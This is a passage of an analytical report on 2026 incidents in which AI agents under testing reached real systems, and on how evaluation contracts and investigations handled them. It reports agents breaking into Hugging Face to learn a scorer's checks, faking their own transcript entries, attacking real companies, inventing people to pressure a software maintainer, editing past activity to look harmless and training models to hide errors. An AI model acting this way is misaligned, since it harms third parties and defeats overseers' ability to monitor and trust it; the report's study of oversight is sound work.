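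The number of affected organisations is just as uncertain. Irregular says that different models attacked the same real domain, so adding up the developers' figures might count the same victim more than once. The company that owns the domain could appear in the accounts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If so, several models may have broken into it over months before anyone told it.

At least four clients were affected. Irregular hasn't said publicly that there were no others, and its September statement referred only to the "relevant" developers. Its audit may also have missed incidents. Irregular wrote on 14 August that it had reviewed all the relevant logs, but Anthropic credits the discovery of the January incident to its own work on transcripts that month. A developer that relied only on a warning from Irregular could have missed an older incident.

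EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity, and that the model had accessed information and changed a website's database. This was a substantial review of one incident, whereas Anthropic searched for incidents that nobody had reported.

The cause of the open connection is only slightly clearer than it was in August. According to EconoTimes, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg on 3 November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected this the same day. He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the problem. He also cited time pressures. The dated incidents run from January to early July, so either the controls were missing for about half a year or Irregular left them out repeatedly.

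The time pressure was probably real. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which typically involves thousands of simulations. In Anthropic's incidents, each affected run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The longest would have used nearly half of even a 72-hour schedule, leaving little time for anyone to read what the model had done before the results were due. But time pressure better explains why nobody read the transcripts than why nobody checked the network settings. Irregular could have checked those before the first run, and again only when something changed.

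Lahav's account and Meta's statement both suggest that Irregular simply made a mistake. Anthropic also refers to a misconfiguration, but adds that there was a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Sabin's source said that Irregular and the developers were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and that the tests typically had internet access. But OpenAI says its tests were supposed to be isolated.

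A misconfiguration means somebody failed to apply an agreed setting, while a misunderstanding means the two sides never properly agreed on one. Irregular's plan for a clearer process to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers hints at a misunderstanding. The contracts would help settle the question, but they are not public, and as of 3 November Irregular had announced no date for its promised white paper on safer testing. Without the agreed specification for at least one of these tests, outsiders can't tell whether Irregular ignored an instruction to close the connection or nobody wrote one down.

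## How do layers of contracting keep results from the people responsible?

For about half a year, at least two organizations had evidence of Irregular's open internet connection. Irregular ran the machines, and Anthropic had transcripts in which Claude attacked real companies. Nobody linked the two pieces of evidence until July 2026.

Economists would call this a principal–agent problem. A principal hires an agent to do work the principal can't easily observe, and the agent may do less than expected or report only part of what it finds. Each subcontract repeats the problem, and a result can fail to reach the people responsible even if nobody lies.

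### Scores without transcripts

A developer that hires an evaluator mostly wants an answer. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, Irregular scores how effectively a model hacks its target, or which techniques it tries when the task is impossible, and then recommends safeguards. A score can hide what the model did. If only finding the flag counts, a model that breaks into the wrong company and never finds the flag gets the same score as a model that gave up.

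Irregular's staff can't realistically read every transcript. The company has roughly 45 employees and usually two or three days to run thousands of simulations. If an evaluation has 3,000 runs and each transcript takes half an hour to read, reading them all would take 1,500 hours. Working eight hours a day for three days, 45 people have 1,080 hours in total.

A client that reads transcripts at all will therefore probably read a sample. Anthropic's first search, which found six affected runs among 141,006, shows how poorly a random sample would have done. If a reviewer reads a fraction *f* of the runs, the chance of missing any one affected run is 1 − *f*, and the chance of missing all six is (1 − *f*)^6. The chance of reading at least one is therefore:

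```
P = 1 − (1 − f)^6
```

The six runs belonged to three incidents, one with four runs and two with one each. The last column gives the chance of reading at least one run from every incident, which is (1 − (1 − *f*)^4) × *f*².

| Share of runs read | Number of runs | Chance of at least one affected run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | 0.0004% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% |
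| 39% | 54,992 | 95% | 13% |

A reviewer who read 39% of the runs would almost certainly learn that something was wrong but would probably miss at least one of the victims.

The formula assumes that every run is equally likely to be sampled, that exactly six runs were affected, and that the reviewer recognises every affected run they read. The last assumption is the most doubtful, since some of Anthropic's monitors missed the PyPI attack. If reviewers recognise only half of the affected runs they read, the 10% sample has a 26% chance of identifying at least one.

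A targeted search does much better because it looks for signs that affected runs tend to leave, such as public web addresses in an environment that should be closed. Suppose a filter flags 2% of the runs, as Anthropic's later and larger search did, and has a 90% chance (an invented figure) of flagging each affected run. Reading the roughly 2,800 flagged transcripts would then give an 81% chance of finding all three incidents. Even this overstates how well filters work, because their mistakes tend to come in groups. Anthropic's first search missed an entire set of transcripts, including the one with the January incident. A small random sample is still worth reading as a check on the filter.

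The Record suggested that Irregular may have contradicted itself by calling manual review insufficient and then promising much more of it. The two positions are compatible if staff read the runs that a filter selects, though reading more runs at random would achieve little.

### Two parties and one unread log

Both Anthropic and Irregular could have read the logs. When two companies can check, each may do so less often because it expects the other to. Suppose a company working alone would check the logs 60% of the time. If two companies each check only 30% of the time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, which is lower than with one company alone.

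Neither company has admitted to thinking this way. They may have believed that a closed environment didn't need watching. Either way, for each kind of record, the contract should name one party that must read it and set a deadline.

In the UK AI Security Institute's summer incident, by contrast, the institute was running the test and monitoring its security itself. According to OpenAI, the test began on 25 July, the institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within roughly an hour. That took three days, far less than the several months in the earlier case, even though the institute had deliberately turned on internet access and some outside traffic was normal. One case doesn't prove much, and unusual transfers may be easier to spot than a quiet break-in.

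The institute then took six more days to tell OpenAI. Even with good monitoring, others learn of a finding only when the organisation doing the monitoring tells them.

### What a contractor can't tell its other clients

A contractor with several clients is often the only party that can see a pattern. At Irregular's stated upper limit of one incident per 10,000 advanced simulations, a client with 3,000 runs has about a 26% chance of at least one incident, though this estimate is rough because incidents cluster in particular tests. Even if the environment was open throughout, a client that read all of its own transcripts would most likely find nothing wrong.

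Confidentiality terms can stop the contractor from sharing what it sees. Developers have good reason to want these terms, because they don't want rivals to learn which unreleased models they are testing or how well the models perform. But a strict clause could force a contractor to choose between breaking its promise to one client and leaving its other clients exposed.

Irregular's case is better than its public silence suggests, because it privately told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers. Confidentiality therefore didn't prevent the warning, at least once Anthropic had raised the alarm. A contractor can usually describe a fault without revealing anything about a client or its model, for example by giving the dates when its own isolation controls were missing.

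Confidentiality did more damage in the dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, where it kept information from people at the bottom of the chain. OpenAI commissioned the benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, which paid mathematicians to write problems. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms. OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can see them and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only ahead of OpenAI's o3 model announcement that December.

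Many contributors to FrontierMath didn't know that OpenAI had funded it and had access to the problems. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules to keep the problems secret, while OpenAI had access to them. Some might not have taken part if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the post on 19 January 2025 that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who funded the work and that OpenAI had access to much of the data. Epoch's later account differs somewhat, saying that the agreement did not prevent it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor without naming it, which Besiroglu wrote it had done with some of the mathematicians. The contract therefore explains why Epoch didn't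 name OpenAI to contributors, but not why it didn't tell some of them there was a sponsor. Epoch has accepted that its communication should have been more systematic.

The terms were also unclear to outsiders trying to judge OpenAI's results. Besiroglu wrote as if the held-out set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said Epoch was still developing it. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would own and have access to even the held-out problems, so Epoch could not test OpenAI's models on questions nobody at the company had seen. His objection is fair, but withholding the solutions still helps, because OpenAI would have to solve very hard problems before it could train on the answers. Epoch AI now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has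 exclusive access to part of it. The same disclosure in the contributors' agreements would have prevented most of the dispute.

### Notice that covers only one job

An evaluator that discovers its environment was open may have no duty to tell a client whose model happened not to attack anybody. According to a column in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, most incident clauses cover only the client's own engagement. They require the vendor to notify the client if somebody accessed the client's data, exposed its passwords or acted without authority in its test. The column doesn't quote any contracts, so it is hard to tell how common such clauses are in this field.

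The client would still want to know, because an open connection can change the results. A model that can look things up may score higher than it would in the closed test the client paid for. The client might then misreport the model's capability to its board or add safeguards for the wrong reason. Irregular says it informed the "relevant" developers, who may or may not include clients whose models did not misbehave.

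Tests for different clients can also affect one another. In the UK institute's incident, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. A notice covering only OpenAI's test would have left out where the credential came from.

### Findings that stop at a working team

Even a quick warning may achieve little if it goes to the wrong person at the client. An engineer who manages outside tests can rerun a faulty one, but usually can't delay a launch, call the affected company or inform the board. The engineer may also have a deadline, which makes it easy to dismiss a strange transcript as a technical problem.

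Outsiders rarely see layers of contracting keep results from the people responsible, so the evidence is thin. Irregular warned Google in late July, but it isn't public who at Google received the warning or how long it took to reach senior staff. SC Media's column describes a similar gap on the vendor's side, where one team runs the test and another manages the software underneath it. Small chances of failure at each step add up. If a warning has to pass through five people, and each passes it on 90% of the time, it reaches the end only 59% of the time.

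The simplest remedy is for the contract to name the person who receives serious warnings. That person should have the authority to stop testing, and somebody outside the team that commissioned the work should get a copy. The evaluator should also be free to approach the board if nobody replies within a few days.

### When sharing a result is optional

When a government institute relies on an outside evaluator, the results may not reach the institute. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data, as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The two would design tests together, and Scale would run them. Scale AI advertised that developers could test their models once and then "choose whether to share the results" with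 the institute.

This meant the institute didn't need to build its own testing facilities, and small developers could get a decent test without negotiating with a government. A developer may also look harder for problems if it doesn't have to report them. But optional sharing makes serious problems look rarer than they are. Suppose 20 developers take a test and four find a serious problem. If one of those four shares its results, along with 12 of the other 16, the institute sees a problem in one report out of 13, or 8%, when the true rate is 20%. It could treat a developer's failure to share as a bad sign, but only if it knows which developers took the test.

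The agreement produced its first benchmark about 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which Scale published on 28 October 2026. (CAISSI is the institute's latest name.) DualChem consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The benchmark is useful, but it differs from the testing service that Scale announced in 2025. It is unclear whether any developer ever used that service and sent the results to the institute.

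The institute has meanwhile gone directly to developers. In May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. When it runs a test itself, it doesn't have to wait for a developer to forward the score.

Scale AI now criticises the kind of discretion its own agreement offered. In *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), the company complains that developers control what evaluators test and what they disclose, and that the government may never get the information it needs. Scale wants outside evaluators to deliver their findings to the government. The criticism is sound, although Scale sells evaluations and would profit from such a system.

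### Three contract terms

An October 2026 column in SC Media proposes three terms for AI testing contracts. The column is one contributor's commentary, not a standard, and it offers no evidence from contracts that already use them. The proposals are specific enough to test against the problems above.

The evaluator would keep a dated record of each run, listing the environment version, the network policy, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other clients shared the system, and where the evidence is stored. If a serious fault were found in a system, the evaluator would have to notify every client whose runs had used it, even if someone else's test revealed the fault. Those clients could then require the evaluator to check which of their past runs were affected.

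| Problem | Run record | Notice of shared faults | Check of past runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores replace transcripts | Shows which transcripts to read | Little help | Narrows the search |
| Everybody assumes somebody else is watching | Helps if somebody compares it with the agreed settings | Little help | Helps only afterwards |
| Confidentiality between clients | Little help | Solves it, if the notice leaves out the other client | Helps, because the client asks only about its own runs |
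| Notice covers one engagement | Makes a precise notice possible | Solves it | Helps, once the client knows of the fault |
| A finding stops at a working team | No help | Helps only if the contract names a senior recipient | No help |

**Run records** are the best of the three because the other two depend on them. Software can write them automatically, and at 5 kilobytes each, records for all 141,006 of Anthropic's runs would take up less than a gigabyte. If an evaluator doesn't want the records to reveal its methods or the targets in a secret test, it could give the client an identifying number for each version and keep the details in a sealed file until somebody needs them.

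If the software fills in the network entry by copying the intended setting, the record will show "isolated" whether or not the isolation works. Irregular's chief executive has said that nobody had configured the controls, so a copied setting could have been wrong for every affected run. Before each run, the software should try to reach a harmless public address, record the result, and block the run if the connection succeeds in a supposedly closed environment. This check takes seconds and would probably have exposed the open connection before the first incident. It wouldn't catch every route out. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown flaw in a service that the environment was supposed to provide.

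**Notice of shared faults** raises harder questions, starting with who decides whether a fault is serious. Under this proposal it would presumably be the evaluator, which has a reputation to protect. A low threshold would send clients too many warnings about trivial bugs, and lawyers may worry that a notice amounts to an admission of liability. The column addresses some of these concerns by limiting the duty to faults in systems that the client's runs used. It also asks that the notice state which runs and dates were affected, which control failed, whether there was outside traffic, and what evidence the evaluator has yet to examine. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a client might still guess whose test exposed the fault, but that seems a modest drawback compared with leaving a connection open.

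The proposed notice clause would have saved little time in the summer of 2026. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, so even a 24-hour deadline would have saved only about a day. The longer delays came earlier, in the months before anybody noticed the fault and the four days between Anthropic's first suspicious transcripts and its call to Irregular. The clause binds only the evaluator, but it should bind the client too, since the client may be the first to notice a fault in shared machines.

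**Checks of past runs** are most valuable to small customers, which can't search hundreds of thousands of transcripts as Anthropic did. The column warns that such a check becomes "archaeology" if the logs have expired or nobody recorded which runs used which settings. With good records, it would take only a database query, and the remaining cost would be storage. The confidentiality objection is weak because each client learns only about its own tests. The main weakness is that the evaluator investigates itself, and Irregular's review of its own logs may have missed the January incident. A client should be able to see the records used for the answer, or send someone to check them.

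Developers are in a good position to demand these terms. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they were continuing to work with Irregular after the incidents. Irregular has promised clearer documentation of each test and agreed rules for sharing transcripts. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems had much less power over a contract between two other organisations. None of the three terms would have helped them, because they lacked the sponsor's name and a list of what it could see.

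### Precedents from other fields

Other industries have had one supplier fail many customers. Attackers compromised Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring product, and used it to reach the company's customers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later charged some of those customers over what they had told investors. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from Recent SEC Cybersecurity Enforcement Actions*, the SEC generally found in the settlements that the companies knew of the intrusion and played it down. Skadden's *Recent SEC Cyber-Related Enforcement Actions Emphasize the Importance of Robust Disclosure Controls* (2024) puts the penalties at $990,000 to $4 million.

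These cases suggest that a customer can't leave its own disclosures to its supplier and needs a reliable way to get technical findings to the people who write those disclosures. The cases are a limited guide to AI testing. The disclosure rules protect investors, so they may not apply to an incident that harms someone outside the company but hardly affects the developer's finances. Two commissioners also dissented, and Skadden expected the next administration to take a different approach.

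Certification authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, offer a more open example. Mozilla's *CA/Lessons Learned* draws on more than 1,000 incidents involving them since 2014 and sorts the recurring problems by cause and remedy, so one authority can learn from another's mistake without a contract between them. The comparison is loose, because outsiders can inspect a faulty certificate but not a confidential AI test. Evaluators could still publish the fault, the dates and the fix without naming the client or the model, and developers could require this when hiring them.

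## Who investigates when a test goes wrong?

An evaluator that tests a model before release makes its own records and can repeat a failed run, but an accident investigator can't repeat the accident and has to rely on records kept by others, who would often prefer a mild verdict. In three of the main cases of summer 2026, the organisation that ran or commissioned the test also led the investigation and decided whether to involve outsiders, and each time it turned to METR.

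| | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's four incidents | UK AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who led | OpenAI, with METR and Redwood Research answering seven agreed questions | Anthropic, with a METR review to follow | UK AISI, which said it intended to involve METR |
| What the outsiders could see | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' message board and nine researchers | Transcripts, including some from outside the incident period, and staff | Still under discussion in August |
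| Who paid the outsiders | Nobody, but OpenAI gave free use of its models | METR's standard policy is to take no fee | METR's standard policy is to take no fee |
| Who could change the text | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | Anthropic's announcement doesn't say | UK AISI wrote its own account |
| Main gap | OpenAI's safeguards, training and response | No outside findings by the end of October | When the agents understood that their targets were real |

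### OpenAI chose the questions and the dates

OpenAI and METR agreed terms on 29 July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, and METR and Redwood published a joint report. METR took no fee, but it had free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over six days. It used them to read OpenAI's transcripts, so the free access was hardly a gift, but few outside groups could have paid for the same analysis themselves.

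Six of the seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. These resemble questions in a proposal for incident investigations that METR had published in July. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the ExploitGym test contributed. METR had also proposed asking whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The agreement left out those three questions, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

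OpenAI limited the period METR could investigate to 26 June to 13 July. At Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. METR could not investigate the earlier message board use or the later compromises.

A narrow scope was reasonable for three people with six days, and METR's expertise is in how models behave. But none of the seven questions was about OpenAI's decisions. Six were about the models, and the seventh was about a test that somebody else had designed.

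### What the outsiders found

According to METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which it did.

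The agents seem to have broken into another company mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. METR could discover this mistake only by comparing the agents' reasoning with OpenAI's settings.

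METR came close to publishing with much weaker evidence. OpenAI later calculated that the transcripts METR had after its first visit held only about 30% of the relevant activity. On 3 August METR proposed a broader set. OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the existing data because collecting the rest would take much longer, and METR agreed to continue as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI changed its mind after repeating METR's completeness check, and invited the investigators back on 12 August. They learned only on that third visit that agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR back, but METR had no right to insist on the visit.

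The final set was much better, though METR may be slightly too confident in it. METR traced 99 of the 100 board messages it checked to agents whose transcripts it held, and concluded that those agents wrote well over 95% of the messages. That result is also compatible with about 5% of the messages coming from agents that METR never saw.

A more serious weakness is that the AI agents METR used to read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case Sol failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and a second copy of Sol, reviewing the case for METR, suggested the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no sign that Sol had lied, but doubts it would have noticed if Sol had. OpenAI would understandably refuse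 to send these transcripts to a rival's model, but a model with public weights, running on OpenAI's own machines, could have provided a second reading.

### What OpenAI's report covers

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. At 37 pages, it is shorter than METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but it covers much that METR's could not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes those warnings and reports that agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. In a separate test, another internal model created an administrator credential from material that earlier agents left behind.

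In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) said that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. METR did not see the report before publication, and its job did not include confirming the report's claims.

The outside report therefore added the scale of the attack, the agents' reasoning and a list of what the investigators couldn't see. The public depends on OpenAI and the advisers it hired for an account of the missed warnings and failed safeguards. This division is unfortunate, because a company has more reason to go easy on itself over warnings it missed than over how its agents talked to one another. To its credit, OpenAI did disclose the warnings.

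Hugging Face's records are a useful check on both reports. The company says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which matches METR's transcripts. An organisation that suffers a break-in keeps logs that neither the developer nor its chosen investigator controls, so investigators should ask for them early.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR states at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

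OpenAI's comments were not limited to secrets, and METR edited the report's emphasis and tone in response. METR also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing the worry, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

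### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic took longer to reach an agreement with METR, but the terms it has described are better in some respects. On 30 July, Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts and could query the models involved. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still described the review as only planned. Anthropic announced a signed agreement on 9 September. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. The work covers all four incidents and runs for eight weeks at first.

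METR does not appear to have published its review by the end of October 2026. The review is not yet late, since eight weeks from the announcement would end on 4 November and METR would still have to finish writing. Anthropic can decline to extend the agreement, though it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. In describing the agreement, Anthropic promises "wide-ranging access" but doesn't specify whether METR can query the models, which the two sides had discussed in July, or whether Anthropic can redact the report.

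Anthropic found the January incident while gathering transcripts for METR, so the review was useful even before it started. Having to hand over its files gives a company a good reason to look through them first.

Anthropic's own assessment shows why the scope of METR's work matters. Anthropic found that in its four incidents, Claude never tried to hide what it had done or to coordinate with other agents. But in UK AISI's July test, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying of the four incidents, edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody challenged it in public. An agent in the same test left public messages offering to work with others.

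Anthropic says its assessment doesn't cover UK AISI's incident and that it plans to study the transcripts from that incident. The assessment's findings about the four incidents may well be right, but they are a poor basis for generalizing about how Mythos 5 behaves. A METR review of the same four incidents would have the same limitation. METR's question about broader patterns, which OpenAI's agreement left out, is the right one to ask here, and access to transcripts from other periods should help METR answer it.

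### The UK institute investigates itself

UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to test hacking ability. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, with internet access switched on and the developers' cyber filters switched off. On 28 July, the institute was alerted by unusual transfers through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real software project on GitHub.

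AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because the instructions didn't forbid such behaviour, and in some runs an error in them led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. The error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

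In the most serious case, the agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The institute is less open about whom it told and when. In its account of 4 August, it mentions notifying GitHub, the users involved and other affected parties, but doesn't say when it did so or when it told the developers. OpenAI heard only the day before. The maintainer, who had spent time arguing with invented people, had a strong claim to a prompt explanation, but the institute doesn't say when he or she received one.

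No outsider appears to have reviewed the institute's account before publication. The institute said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review and was still working out the scope. UK AISI published a further analysis on 23 October of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack, but its list of posts up to 26 October includes no outside review. Anthropic's planned study of the same transcripts will be a useful second opinion. But Anthropic might prefer to blame the test's design and the institute the model, so METR's review is still worth having.

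The institute's account is still unusually candid. The institute admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. General security monitoring caught the activity, but it had not been designed to watch a test in progress.

AISI promised these changes:

- Staff must justify internet access for each test, and the simulated networks get the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had.
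- New monitoring will watch each test as it runs and be able to block actions that are out of scope.
- Staff will check that each task is correctly specified and has a solution by the intended route.
- The institute will search its past tests for similar behaviour.

On 1 October UK AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

The network controls matter most, because with suitable limits the agents could not have reached GitHub's users at all. Checking the tasks is the easiest change, and other evaluators should copy it. Impossible or faulty tasks preceded much of the misbehaviour here and in the Hugging Face breach. Another simple improvement would be to give the model a way to stop, since in the January incident at Anthropic the model tried to abort its task and couldn't.

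### What an investigator needs

**Investigators need complete records.** They should choose the search that selects the transcripts. OpenAI's first search looked for known steps of the intrusion, and a search like that is likely to miss agents that contributed in other ways. The records should also include the time of every action. OpenAI's transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so METR had to estimate when each action happened from clues such as clock readings. When it tested this method on times it already knew, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Recording the times would have taken almost no effort and saved the investigators this work.

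METR asked to speak to researchers who were investigating the breach. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the agents may have treated each other's requests as instructions. This explanation is plausible, but METR couldn't pursue it because it was out of scope. Investigators should also be able to question the people who approved the test's settings and those who saw the early warnings. Employees need permission to discuss confidential matters, and Anthropic has promised to give it.

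**Training records** matter less to a tester, who can measure a model's behavior without knowing its cause, than to an investigator, who has to ask whether the developer taught the model to behave badly. Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the source of Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence that its targets were real. It found examples in training runs, but they did not become more common as training continued, and it identified no single cause. Anthropic's findings may be correct, but a training mistake would embarrass any developer, so an outsider should check them.

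**The model itself.** Anthropic revised its explanation of its incidents after restarting its models, but METR couldn't restart the main model in the Hugging Face breach. Questioning a model is a weaker method, since Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Investigators can also recreate an incident to check whether newer models would repeat it. In one such test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

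**Freedom to report gaps** is the most important of these because it lets readers see the other shortcomings. OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the high-level scope and terms of its work, so readers know that METR could not examine the safeguards, the training or the events after 13 July. An investigator should also be free to list what it requested and did not receive, so that any limits a developer places on an investigation are public.

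Relying on METR for all three cases could let it compare incidents that each organisation sees only in part. But whatever this one nonprofit tends to overlook could then be missed in every review. METR also needs the same developers' cooperation for its ordinary tests.

METR also has its own tests and systems to look after. In a post of 31 August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It also disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. After an investigation with security consultants, METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. If one of METR's own tests did harm somebody, another organisation would have to lead the investigation. Transluce, which also investigates incidents, could do this, and could take on some of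 the developers' cases in the meantime.

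## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company (CNBC, 2026). Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). An embedded evaluator works inside a developer over a period, with access to staff and internal material. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach had some of that access, but only for six days and only after the damage was done. An embedded evaluator should already be there while the company trains a model and starts to use it, when the company can still change course.

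### What an insider can check

A pre-release tester usually gets a nearly finished model and a narrow question. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, examined whether the model could speed up AI research. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR explicitly excluded alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developer intends.

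Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the breach supports it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test, so an outside evaluator who arrived shortly before launch would have been too late.

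Many bad habits begin in **training**. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its answers, and the records show what it tried and what was rewarded. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone who tests only the finished model may notice that it hides errors, but can't tell when this started or whether training rewarded it. Some pre-release tests reach a little further back. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July test of Sol that also covered pre-release checkpoints, though querying a checkpoint doesn't reveal what the company rewarded.

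Training data can also show whether a developer taught its model to pass a particular test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gives the example of testing whether a model resists being shut down. He thinks outsiders need the training data and evaluation logs to tell whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. If the developer did, a good score is poor evidence of how the model would behave in a situation it hadn't practised.

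Internal use often starts long before release. Apollo worries that a misaligned model could run itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Records of internal use partly address this problem because they show the model doing real work, though it might suspect that somebody is watching that too.

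Evaluators learn where to look from **conversations with staff**. A log can show that somebody changed a setting, but usually not why or who objected. During the Hugging Face investigation, an OpenAI researcher offered a plausible explanation for the agents' cooperation.

Safety decisions are also hard to see from outside, and no amount of testing the model will reveal them. An insider could check whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs a model, what staff did after an alert, and whether a launch went ahead despite someone's objection.

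TecnoAndroid also reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, believe permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face breach. That is possible, but OpenAI's own staff had warning signs weeks earlier and did not prevent it. An outsider might also have misread those signs, and would have had no power to stop the test. A more modest but stronger argument is that outside observers are more likely to follow up an odd result, because their only job is to look for trouble and they have no launch to prepare.

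There is some direct evidence that evaluators working inside a company can find flaws. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI, where they could read internal code and documents and speak with some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers discovered several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

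### The two programmes

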